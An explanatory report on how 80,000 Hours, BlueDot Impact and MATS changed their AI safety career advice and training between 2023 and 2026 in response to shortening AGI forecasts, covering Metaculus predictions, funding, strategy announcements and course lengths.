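# How AI safety career advice shifted toward short AGI timelines, 2023–2026

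## The advisers, the training programmes and the forecasts behind their advice

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in the field do technical research on AI systems or work on policies for companies and governments to adopt. Several nonprofits help newcomers enter the field. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, BlueDot Impact teaches short courses, and MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

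Since 2023, advisers and training programmes have increasingly planned around the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, arrives within a few years. Someone who expects AGI in twenty years can comfortably take a doctorate before looking for a job, while someone who expects it in four may do better to start looking now. People disagree, even within the field, about how far career advice should follow the shorter forecasts.

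### Three organisations and their main funder

80,000 Hours began in Oxford in 2011, when Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill were about to graduate and could find no career advice that compared jobs by how much good they did. They named it after the number of hours in a typical career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation now acknowledges that AI could shorten the average career, but says it wants to help people use their time well even if they have only 20,000 hours left.

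80,000 Hours takes its method from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and counts itself part of that movement. An effective altruist with £1,000 to give away would compare charities by, say, lives saved per pound before choosing one. 80,000 Hours applies the same approach to jobs. It offers written guides, a podcast, videos, a job board and one-on-one advice, all free. It is aimed mainly at people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries, especially the United States and Britain, who have real choices about their work. By early 2026 its website had reached more than 10 million readers and its advisers had spoken one-on-one with over 7,500 people. More than 3,000 people have told the organisation that it led them to change their plans significantly, though that is their own account of the cause. AI has topped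 its ranking of world problems since 2016, and in early 2025 the organisation shifted its strategy further towards AI.

BlueDot Impact works at the next stage, with people who are interested but know little. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and ran its first AI safety course, for 400 participants, in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses, which cover AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Participants read for two or three hours, then meet online for a two-hour discussion in groups of about eight, with a facilitator who knows the subject. Most courses take about five hours a day for five days or about five hours a week for five weeks. BlueDot Impact recommends starting with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course open to people of any background, before taking more specialised ones. The courses are free,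 and BlueDot Impact has also given $12.6 million in grants to people who are changing careers or starting projects.

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is much more selective, admitting about 4–7% of applicants by its own estimate. It runs a 12-week paid fellowship with mentoring in Berkeley or London. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, and over 80% of them get it. For the summer 2027 cohort, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing and free housing, with mentors from independent research groups and AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most fellows used to be training as technical researchers, but the seven tracks now include policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations.

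MATS reports in *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that it has had 631 participants since late 2021 and that 75% of its alumni now work in the field. The 75% figure is better evidence of where fellows end up than of what the fellowship did for them, because a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants will pick many people who would have entered the field without it. Some alumni do credit the programme. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the winter of 2022–23 and went on to lead Apollo Research, a London alignment organisation, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

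80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS fit together as steps, though nobody has to take them in order. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* lists courses, fellowships and open jobs for readers who are persuaded, and it thanks Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, for help in writing it. *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants, describes the ideal candidate as someone who understands the field as well as a person who has finished BlueDot's technical or governance course. In *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!*, the organisers of these short bootcamps also name a BlueDot course as a typical first step. BlueDot and MATS both have alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. 80,000 Hours also has a headhunting service that introduces candidates to hiring managers.

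The three organisations also share a main source of money. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists about £45 million in total donations by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash for 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures also lists a grant of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in all. If these funders changed their minds about when AGI will come, it could affect the budgets of all three organisations.

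### What the forecasts are forecasts of

People use "AGI" to mean different things. Under the definition above, an AI system would count if a company could use it as an accountant one day and a lawyer the next, with results as good as the professionals'. Some authors require more, such as skill with a robot body, and others require less.

A related term, transformative AI, means AI capable enough to cause civilisation-wide change, whatever its design. Specialised systems that together doubled the world's rate of scientific progress would be transformative even if none of them could do most kinds of intellectual work.

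Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human labour. For example, a laboratory's models might propose a new training method, run the experiments overnight and adopt whatever worked, with staff learning of the change the next morning. Many people who worry about early dates watch this threshold most closely, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the other thresholds nearer.

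A timeline is a person's forecast of when one of these thresholds will be reached. It is best given as probabilities over years, such as a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2036 and some chance of a date after 2060. In conversation, people often give only a single year, usually the median, by which they think the threshold is as likely as not to have been reached. "Short timelines" now usually means expecting it to be reached within about two to five years.

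Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people. But respondents gave only a 20% chance of every occupation being automated by 2079. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two forecasts differ so much, and 80,000 Hours suspects that some respondents had not thought the questions through.

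### How the expected dates moved

People discussing the change often cite the drop in the average AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The forecast fell from 50 years away to five in about five years, though 80,000 Hours, which drew the graph they rely on, gives the period as four years.

Matthew Barnett (2020) put the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, to Metaculus users on 23 August 2020. It has four conditions, including general robotic ability, so an AI that could do any office job might still fail. An AI could also pass without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. In early 2025 the median of 1,499 forecasters was April 2030, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. That median fits the "five years" well. The "50 years"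 is less certain, because 80,000 Hours calls it a mean under the graph and a median in the text. The two can differ widely here, since a few forecasts centuries away can make the mean much later while hardly changing the median. By October 2025 the median had moved later, to October 2033.

Metaculus has a second question, easily mistaken for Barnett's, about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower bar. Among other things, a single system must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In early 2020 forecasters expected this around 2050. When The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, they expected it in January 2026. About a year earlier, their forecast had been October 2042.

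Forecasts outside Metaculus give different dates, but most have also moved earlier. Ajeya Cotra's older "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power that transformative AI would need by comparison with living brains, had a median of 2052. The research group Epoch AI found it the most compelling model of its type. In Grace's survey, the median date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an exceptional record and a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. Its dates had also moved earlier since 2022. By January 2025, leaders of AI companies were talking of AGI within two to five years.

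80,000 Hours concludes that every group it looked at had shortened its estimates. For one group, "superforecasters" (people with a record of predicting political events well), it cites only one survey. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released that November, 33 of them gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. One survey cannot show how their estimates changed afterwards.

The meaning of "short" and "long" timelines changed as forecasts shortened. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the earlier debate in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an essay published in her newsletter *Rising Tide* on 1 April. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines held that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years and that preparation could take just as long, so work should begin. People with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years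 or so, and wanted attention to go to existing problems such as bias and surveillance. As late as 2016, Toner notes, one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, sceptics were giving dates in the 2030s.

A reader who commented on Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought its observation about sceptics held only for people in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and the physicists had laughed.

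### Why a date matters to a career

A graduate who wants to do AI safety research might consider a two-year master's degree followed by a four-year doctorate. Those six years would build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that help a person achieve more later. But if the decisive period, in which people settle how the arrival of AGI will go, starts in five years, the graduate will spend its first year finishing a thesis. If that period is also brief, even good preparation will have been worth very little.

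Nobody knows when the decisive period will come, so choosing a career plan is a bet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-year doctoral plan would be worth 10 units of good if there is time to complete it and nothing otherwise, while a quick route through a course and a fellowship would be worth 4 units either way. If there is a 30% chance that the decisive period comes too early for the doctorate, the doctoral plan is worth 7 units on average and is still better. At 60% the two plans are equal, and above that the quick route is better. The example is crude, since a doctoral student can do useful research before graduating and someone who starts quickly can keep learning, but it shows why advisers care about the whole spread of a forecast and not only its middle.

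The calculation changes again if work does more good in one scenario than in another. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Suppose the quick starter's work would do twice as much good if AGI came early, 8 units instead of 4. The two plans would then be equally good if the probability of early AGI were about 43%, so a person could reasonably hurry to prepare for a scenario they think probably won't happen.

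One possible source of leverage is neglectedness, meaning how few people and resources already go to a problem. Extra effort usually counts for more on neglected problems, just as the first doctor in a town does more good than the fiftieth. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work full-time on reducing the risks from AI, compared with millions on older causes such as cancer or climate change. If the field keeps growing, someone who joins this year will have fewer colleagues than someone who completes a doctorate first.

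## How 80,000 Hours changed its advice between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, 80,000 Hours told readers considering a doctorate that the date of AGI should make little difference to their decision. By 2025, it was telling newcomers to look for a relevant job immediately or spend one to three years learning a skill. In between, its staff had come to expect AGI sooner. They had put AI at the top of their list of world problems long before that, and they did not rewrite all of their older advice.

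### The 2023 advice on doctorates

The passage on doctorates comes from 80,000 Hours' career review of technical AI safety research, published on its website and then, lightly edited, on the Effective Altruism Forum. 80,000 Hours expected AI to transform society "over the coming decades" and thought AI capable of this could plausibly exist by the end of the 2030s. On that timeline, someone who began a five-year doctorate in 2023 would graduate in 2028, probably years before such AI existed.

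80,000 Hours distinguished research leads, who propose projects and manage teams, from contributors, who carry out the research and are often engineers. It thought leads probably did more good, and it called a doctorate "practically the default" for becoming one, because doctoral students practise setting and pursuing their own research agenda. A doctorate takes four to six years. Applicants in machine learning would probably need published papers first, and might have to work as research assistants for a year or two to get them, so the route could take as long as eight years. 80,000 Hours had seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in under a year, though.

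80,000 Hours gave several reasons for paying little attention to timelines. One was that some jobs do far more good than others and people differ greatly in how well they suit them, so choosing the right path would usually matter more than a few years' delay. It also thought that uncertainty about when AGI would arrive made delay less harmful. That does not follow in general, because a wider spread of possible dates includes more early ones as well as more late ones. The reason it considered most important, that a doctorate is more than a delay, is harder to dismiss. A doctoral student with a good supervisor and topic can do useful safety research before graduating, the first years of any career are spent largely on learning, and a student who discovers that time is short can drop out.

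Most of this advice is still online, so the advice readers got in 2026 depended partly on which page they opened. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' review *AI safety technical research* still used the phrase "the coming decades". It also said that a place on a top-ten machine learning doctorate would put readers on track to become a research lead, and one heading said that the choice "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". Staff have edited the page since 2023. They changed "labs" to "companies", updated the name of METR (an organisation that tests AI models) and added podcast episodes, including one on the case for and against AGI in under eight years. They left the passage on timelines unchanged, and it is unclear whether they still agree with it or have not got round to revising it.

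Shorter timelines were already affecting 80,000 Hours' internal decisions in 2023. It had run a headhunting service from 2018 until January 2021, when it stopped because early data suggested that one-on-one advice was more cost-effective and it had too many programmes for its size. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said it had restarted the service in 2023 because it knew more potential candidates, there were more suitable jobs, and it thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. It published that explanation two years after the decision, so hindsight may have affected it. An organisation that expects a decisive period soon will prefer filling a current vacancy with an experienced person to inspiring a student who might fill one in 2033.

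### The strategy change of March 2025

Niel Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in January 2024, after more than a year of interim leadership. He announced the larger change on 20 March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). The organisation would now put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

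80,000 Hours gave three reasons. First, it thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this on the resources going into AI development and the speed of recent progress, and promised a fuller argument in a forthcoming guide. Second, it believed people had a "window of opportunity" to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. Third, it thought it was well placed to help more people use that window.

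The forecast date of AGI and the limited window for influence are separate arguments, though they support each other. AGI might arrive in 2030 with AI rules still unsettled. But a government might also fix its main ones in 2027, and anyone who wanted to influence them would have to hurry even if AGI didn't arrive until 2045. A reader who doubted the forecast could therefore still accept part of the case for moving quickly.

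80,000 Hours set four goals for 2025. It planned to develop deeper views about the biggest risks from AI and how to reduce them, and to explain those risks, and how people could help, in its articles, podcast and videos. It also planned to connect more users with jobs by expanding headhunting, approaching promising people directly and publicising important vacancies. Finally, it wanted a faster internal culture, with more automation and more staff, because it expected events to speed up.

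80,000 Hours said it was "hugely raising" its bar for new material unrelated to AGI, and told readers to assume that it would publish no new articles of that kind for the foreseeable future. It also said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and would do less to build the effective altruism community. It explained that it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first.

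80,000 Hours began judging each piece of work by how much it would help AI go better, even if the work was not about AI. An article on engineered pandemics could qualify, because AI might make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Existing articles and podcast episodes stayed online, though 80,000 Hours warned that it might promote those on other subjects less. The job board would still list jobs outside AI but be more selective about them. Listing these jobs took little time away from finding AI jobs, whereas writing unrelated articles took writers away from AGI. 80,000 Hours also went ahead with a book version of its general career guide, which was nearly finished and already had a publisher.

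80,000 Hours suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own best guess about AGI timelines, and consider whether to choose work that would produce results sooner. It thought that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI, but still did not believe that everyone who wanted to do the most good should work on AI.

80,000 Hours described the change as a bet that might not pay off. It promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong so that it could react quickly. It said these might include new information about the path of AI or about its own ability to help. It named no forecast or result that would count as failure, and said it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing course and would revisit its goals after 2025.

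### What staff already believed

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, nine years before the announcement. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that, at the time of the ranking, OpenAI had just been founded and DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go. 80,000 Hours responded with what Todd called a "mini call to action". Todd did not follow it then. He preferred to build the effective altruism movement, because its members could switch to another problem if AI turned out to matter less. As timelines shortened, he found the case for working directly on AI stronger, so he changed jobs.

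Before 2025, many of Todd's colleagues also regarded AI as the most important problem, and some had organised their work around it. The advisers already gave priority to people interested in reducing its risks. But the podcast covered many subjects, so its staff had to change their work more. 80,000 Hours said the shift was not big at the most general level, since it was still helping people use their careers to do good and still ranked AI first. But it wanted the new direction to "cause real change" in its priorities and culture.

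Short timelines therefore help to explain why 80,000 Hours stopped producing much on anything other than AI, but they cannot explain why it put AI first. The March announcement drew both objections and support. In a reply under it, a staff member wrote that the website did not fully reflect the urgency that the team thought rapid AI progress deserved. The announcement brought what the organisation published closer to what many staff believed.

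### A guide to careers in the age of AGI

The promised guide turned the strategy into advice for individuals. In 2025 Todd summarised it in a primer, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. He advised people with some work experience, typically aged 25 or over, to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply for jobs. If they didn't get one, he suggested asking people in the field how to improve their chances over the next 3 to 12 months. He wrote that people just starting out might also get a junior job or fellowship right away, but that most would need at least one to three years to build a useful skill first.

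Todd's list of skills was much wider than technical research, and included machine learning engineering, policy, information security, communications, running organisations and forecasting. Todd also suggested detours that could be worth taking to build career capital, such as finishing university, taking a master's degree in machine learning or getting an entry-level job in policy. A doctorate was not among the examples. The times suggested for these detours are shorter than the four to six years the 2023 review allowed for a doctorate, but the two documents are not quite comparable, because the review was for would-be researchers and the primer was for anyone who might help.

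The primer's urgency came from an argument about the pace of AI progress. AI companies had been improving their models by using more computing power and research effort each year, which took a growing share of the economy and of the available researchers. Todd expected this growth to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032, so, roughly speaking, either AGI would arrive within five years or progress would slow considerably. In *The case for prioritising AI risks*, 80,000 Hours concluded that the chance of powerful AI was unusually high until about 2030 and lower afterwards, so people should switch soon and could return to their old careers if AGI failed to arrive. A software engineer could probably do that easily, but a student who had turned down a funded doctorate might not get a second offer.

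In the primer, Todd thought that even if AGI came in three to five years, there would be unusually good opportunities to help for another one to ten years while companies and governments put it to use. He therefore advised people to plan for a period of 4 to 15 years, and to be ready for useful work to remain after 2040, rather than drop everything. He concluded that spending a year to become 30% more productive than one would otherwise have been was "probably a good deal".

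The arithmetic supports this for most of that range. Suppose the year of training produces nothing directly and each later year is worth 1.3 ordinary years. The training then makes up for the lost year about four years and four months after it starts. Over four years, a person who trained would do 3.9 years' worth of work, slightly less than without training, but over 15 years they would do 18.2. Todd's view of when the work matters most also favours training. According to the primer, the most important moments will probably come when companies first deploy AI powerful enough to set the course of the future, so a person should aim to be in a good position by then.

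Todd's recommendation also depended on age. People under 24 should generally build career capital, people over 30 should generally use the skills they already had, and those in between could do either. Everyone should also have a backup plan in case AGI took much longer. Todd still thought fit could outweigh the other considerations, and suggested that people could achieve at least ten times as much on a path that really suited them. The 2023 advice on doctorates had given a similar reason, among others, but Todd now applied it within a plan that had a deadline.

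### How the organisation changed

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours reported what its teams had done since the announcement. The web team had added a section on AI and published articles on AI misuse, people using AI to seize power, and the gradual loss of human influence. The podcast team was hiring to release more episodes about AI, and was considering going from 30–45 interviews a year to as many as three episodes a week. The job board team was featuring AGI-related jobs more prominently. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, it would rely more on outside evaluators, and accepted that it might miss some jobs at less established organisations.

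The advisers accepted fewer applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. This change is consistent with short timelines, since established professionals can often contribute earlier than students. The headhunters built a system that used a language model to search for candidates, which cut the human work per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. They completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than twice their previous record, but did not yet know how the results compared with human searches.

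80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that the team later moved effort from fully automated searches to human searches with AI assistance. The team had decided that a few excellent searches for the best organisations were worth more than many good ones. It gave up some speed, which had been one of the new strategy's aims, to improve quality.

Some of the changes in the September review had little to do with AGI. 80,000 Hours had left its parent charity, Effective Ventures, in April 2025 to gain more legal, financial and reputational independence. A staff member explained in a comment on 80,000 Hours' forum summary that it split into a charity and a non-profit company because some of its work, such as advising someone on a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what British regulators consider clearly charitable. It also cut its annual marketing budget from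 about $3 million to about $1 million after an internal study found that its advertisements attracted too few promising users for the money.

80,000 Hours grew from the equivalent of about 24 full-time staff and contractors in 2022 to 37 in 2024. It reached 50 staff in early 2026, and about 20 more people joined in the first half of that year. Because this growth began before the new strategy of March 2025, it is weak evidence of the strategy's effects. But the larger staff should have eased the shortage of writers and researchers that 80,000 Hours gave as its reason for dropping other subjects.

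### The date moves later

The forum version of the 2025 announcement still has "AGI by 2030", while the website version, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, now has "within the next decade". The website version also had "AGI by 2030" until at least the end of January 2026, so 80,000 Hours originally gave effective altruists and the public the same date. A footnote records the change. Staff still consider AGI by 2030 plausible, but now think it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They give neither period a probability above half.

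The change came after many people had pushed back their AGI forecasts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July 2026, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said he had made an earlier episode to explain why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time that episode came out, the mood had reversed because programmers had found that new AI agents could complete substantial projects on their own. So 80,000 Hours may have softened its wording just as many others were becoming more confident that AGI would arrive early.

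80,000 Hours revised its best-known article on the subject in a similar way. In *The Case for AGI by 2030*, Todd wrote in 2025 that AGI by then was far from guaranteed but that the argument for it was surprisingly good. By November 2026 the website had an updated version titled *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, with quotations from company leaders as recent as July. It concludes that there is a serious argument for AGI by 2030 and a better than even chance of it by 2035. This is consistent with the footnote. For example, if someone gave AGI a 25% chance before 2030 and a 30% chance in the following five years, the total would be 55%, even though neither period's chance is above 50%.

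80,000 Hours described both transformative AI by the end of the 2030s and AGI by 2030 as "plausible", a word with no agreed probability, so it is hard to say exactly how far its view has moved since 2023. Its strategy did not change with the wording. A later expected date weakens the case for rushing, but does not change the window of opportunity or the shortage of people working on AI risks.

### The book and the strategy of May 2026

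Penguin Random House published the book, *80,000 Hours*, in late May 2026. The organisation had decided in 2024, before the strategy change, to produce it as a new edition of its existing career guide. According to 80,000 Hours, Todd updated the core ideas and added two chapters on AI, one about its effects on the job market and one about why it is society's most pressing problem. The book still focused on finding a career that is fulfilling and does good.

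Todd told 80,000 Hours that most of the book covers general methods for choosing a career, which readers can use whatever problem they care about, and that Todd's own recommendations take up a relatively small part. Those recommendations put AI first, especially the risks of losing control of it and of a few people using it to take power. Todd recommended jobs in operations, communications and government as well as research, and said people could move into such roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

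Todd was more urgent about timing than 80,000 Hours had been ten years earlier, but did not want readers to plan for only the next few years. Todd set out three scenarios, the slowest with a plateau lasting decades, and said that most people should not treat the question as "three years or nothing". The 2025 primer contains much the same advice, but the evidence for an early start to automated AI R&D had changed. On a visit to California in February 2026, Todd was shocked to hear people with good forecasting records give automated AI R&D a 10% chance of starting that year.

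In the same month as the book, 80,000 Hours published its strategy. It kept its focus on advanced AI, whose dangers it considered the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It also called itself "cause-neutral", meaning it would change its focus if it came to think another problem was more pressing. It expected AI to be able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and "potentially much sooner". In a footnote, it explained that it had chosen a conservative date so that the document would not quickly become outdated, and asked readers not to treat that date as its current forecast.

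80,000 Hours' strategy depends little on AGI arriving by 2030. It defended the same focus even if AGI arrived in 2040, citing the scale of the danger, the small number of people working on it and the chance to shape laws that governments were still writing. Its advice to individuals, such as how long to train before looking for a job, depends much more on the date.

### Since May 2026

80,000 Hours does not appear to have published a new strategy in the second half of 2026. Its archive of team posts has only a job advertisement and a statement of cultural values after May. The archive leaves out the half-year updates, but the update for the first half of 2026 was mainly about hiring and producing more. The new values include "prioritisation and urgency", which 80,000 Hours explains as making the most important things happen soon.

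Even so, the tone of 80,000 Hours' advice has become more urgent. In 2026 it published a guide to entering AI safety in three months and a review of grantmaking careers that warns of transformative AI "approaching rapidly" while new money for AI safety remains unspent. Later that year, Wiblin told employees of AI companies that many technical staff believed AI could take over AI R&D completely as early as 2027, and that anyone at a company who agreed should make sure their job either delayed this or made it safer.

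80,000 Hours also began to give different advice to people in different positions. On its *What should you do next?* page, visitors choose whether they work at a leading AI company, have political or public influence, or have professional skills that could affect how people build or use AI. The reasons for acting now differ by group, and none requires AGI by a particular year. Employees of AI companies may soon lose their influence, and the public has not yet divided along party lines over AI. Lawyers, teachers and financiers can help their professions decide how to respond while the question is still open.

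80,000 Hours has not published the warning signs it promised in March 2025, or a test of whether the change is working. The closest it has come is its September 2025 review, where it gave only "our sense" that the change had gone well internally, with more energy and excitement among staff. It also warned that the review was skewed positive, partly because problems are harder to write about briefly.

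80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates had come through the board, though the number of weaker applicants had also risen since 2024. These figures suggest that employers find the board useful. To judge whether narrowing its focus was worthwhile, 80,000 Hours would also need to estimate how many people took up AI safety work because of the change, and how much good it gave up by neglecting everything else.

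## How MATS and BlueDot Impact changed their training

MATS and BlueDot Impact have both grown several times over since 2023, but their main programmes have changed length in opposite directions. BlueDot's standard courses used to take two or three months of part-time study, and people can now finish its introductory course in five days. MATS has lengthened its fellowship from eight weeks to twelve. Leaders of both organisations think AGI could come soon and have given that as a reason for some of their changes, but for others they have given different reasons or none.

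### How MATS grew

MATS started in late 2021 as a pilot for five people, all from an AI safety course in Cambridge that later became BlueDot's. One of them was Ryan Kidd, a physicist who soon joined the organisers and now runs MATS with Christian Smith. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot was fairly informal, with six weeks of part-time reading followed by two months of research.

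MATS's fifth programme, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 fellows. In a retrospective, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that it had accepted 15% of its 429 applicants. They gave the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said MATS expected 120 fellows and 50 to 60 mentors that summer, and would run three programmes that year instead of two. The summer programme would have nearly twice as many places as the 2023–24 one, but MATS was admitting only about 7% of applicants, so demand had grown even faster.

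In 2023 MATS lacked the money to take as many fellows as its mentors wanted. A survey showed that many alumni would have come for less pay, so MATS cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 extra fellows. In summer 2025 it offered $12,000 for ten weeks, still $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. The summer 2027 stipend works out at $40 an hour again, and the computing budget is $24,000, twice the figure Kidd mentioned in January 2026. MATS could have made any of these changes without a view on when AGI would come.

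The views of MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving, may have mattered more. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the funder's staff were more sceptical before the money "really started flowing" and people recognised "the nearness of AGI". MATS set up a committee of the experts whom Coefficient Giving would have consulted anyway, and used their ratings to choose mentors. Coefficient Giving came to trust this process and gave MATS more money. If Kidd is right, shorter timelines helped MATS grow by making its main funder more willing to spend.

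Kidd also used timelines to argue for growing fast. In 2024 he suggested that if making AI safe were as hard as the Apollo programme, it might take about 90,000 scientists and engineers. He did not fully accept the comparison, but he pointed out that the field was growing by 28% a year and would be nowhere near that size by 2031, then the median Metaculus forecast for AGI. Rocket and colleagues put the number of technical researchers at about 500. At Kidd's growth rate, that would become roughly 2,800 by 2031 and would not reach 90,000 until about 2045. The field's growth rate was therefore much more worrying for someone who expected AGI in 2031 than for someone who expected it in the late 2040s.

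### Why MATS broadened its research

In the winter of 2023–24, many MATS fellows worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. It featured in 52% of their final talks by one of the retrospective's counts and 37% by another. Rocket and colleagues thought this was too much. They planned to support more work on evaluations, which test what models can do, and on oversight and control, which aim to supervise AI systems and limit the damage from untrustworthy ones. They wanted to support a variety of research approaches in case some failed.

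MATS also planned to recruit governance mentors, starting with at least two in summer 2024. Its two reasons did not depend on when AGI would arrive. More people in the field had come to think that policy could reduce the risks from AI, and MATS already had the staff and offices to support such work.

By January 2026, Kidd put the programme at about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% research on how AI agents behave and interact, 10% governance and 9% security. Kidd said governance's share had stayed roughly the same for two years, so after its introduction it had grown only about as fast as MATS itself.

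Kidd's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised the case for moving quickly into policy. He said some people now think there is too little time for much research and want to go straight for a global treaty. Kidd agreed that slowing the race between companies was ultimately a job for governments. But he thought governments would need safety methods ready to impose, and that companies would adopt them more readily if they were cheap. He also gave practical reasons for the small governance share. The selection committee, which included governance researchers, had tended to rate governance applicants lower, and other fellowships already specialised in the area.

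MATS has since added more kinds of work. One of its mentors is Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, his stream is for fellows who want to found an AI safety company or start an ambitious project to bring people into the field.

### The dates Kidd plans around

In January 2026 Kidd thought 2033 was a decent median for AGI, relying mainly on Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question. He would not have bet against 2030, the average someone else had calculated from several forecasting sources. He noted that the chance of AGI by 2028 on Metaculus was about 20%, and said people should "front load" their concern towards scenarios before 2033. He reasoned that an earlier AGI would probably be more dangerous because researchers and governments would have had less time to prepare.

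Kidd's median in 2024 had been September 2031, so it shifted later by almost two years while MATS was expanding. MATS therefore cannot have been growing simply because its leaders kept moving their expected date earlier, though they may still have been responding to the chance of a very early date.

Kidd compared MATS to an index fund, which spreads its money widely instead of picking winners. Labenz asked whether someone who expected AGI in 2063 would feel out of place there. Kidd thought MATS had plenty of room for research that would take people decades, because AI systems might eventually do much of it in a short time. A mathematician who laid the groundwork for a slow project now would make it easier to hand over to AI later. This approach depends on AI becoming useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and Kidd acknowledged that a strong camp in the field thinks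 this will never work.

Fellows who take the longest extension can spend about fifteen months at MATS. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows had to find their own funding to continue, and 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. It funded 30 of them, and five others already had grants. By January 2026, about three-quarters of fellows were staying on. Kidd said that much of the best follow-up research happens during the extension, and that MATS was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. He also thought that finishing a bachelor's degree and then a doctorate was a strong option for many people.

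In 2024 someone asked Kidd what MATS and a new Japanese organisation should do if AGI might arrive in 2027. He suggested international coalitions to slow AI development, more applicants from Japan, an office there and introductory courses in Japanese, but he did not suggest shortening the fellowship.

### How BlueDot's courses became shorter

BlueDot's early courses took about five hours a week for two to three months, or roughly 40 to 65 hours. In its plan for 2024, BlueDot said it expected the world's most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already. It wanted participants to weigh the arguments for working on a problem, learn how to assess the risks and get to know others in the field. When it announced its founding, BlueDot had said it wanted more people to work on pressing problems "in an informed way".

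BlueDot later offered a much shorter introduction to transformative AI. It ran for three hours a day over five days, with 20 places on each course. In *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, BlueDot gave the speed of AI progress as a reason to join, writing that AI was "evolving fast" and so was the need for capable people to influence it. This is only loosely an argument about timelines, since it mentions the pace of progress but no date.

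BlueDot's current starting course, AGI Strategy, has 25 hours of content, taken over five days or five weeks. According to BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, the five-day version suits people who can clear a week and want to move fast, and the five-week version suits people with other commitments. Someone with a full-time job can still study part-time, as in 2023, but will finish in about half the time the early courses took. The comparison is not exact, because those courses covered AI alignment or governance in more depth. Participants can take a specialised course after AGI Strategy.

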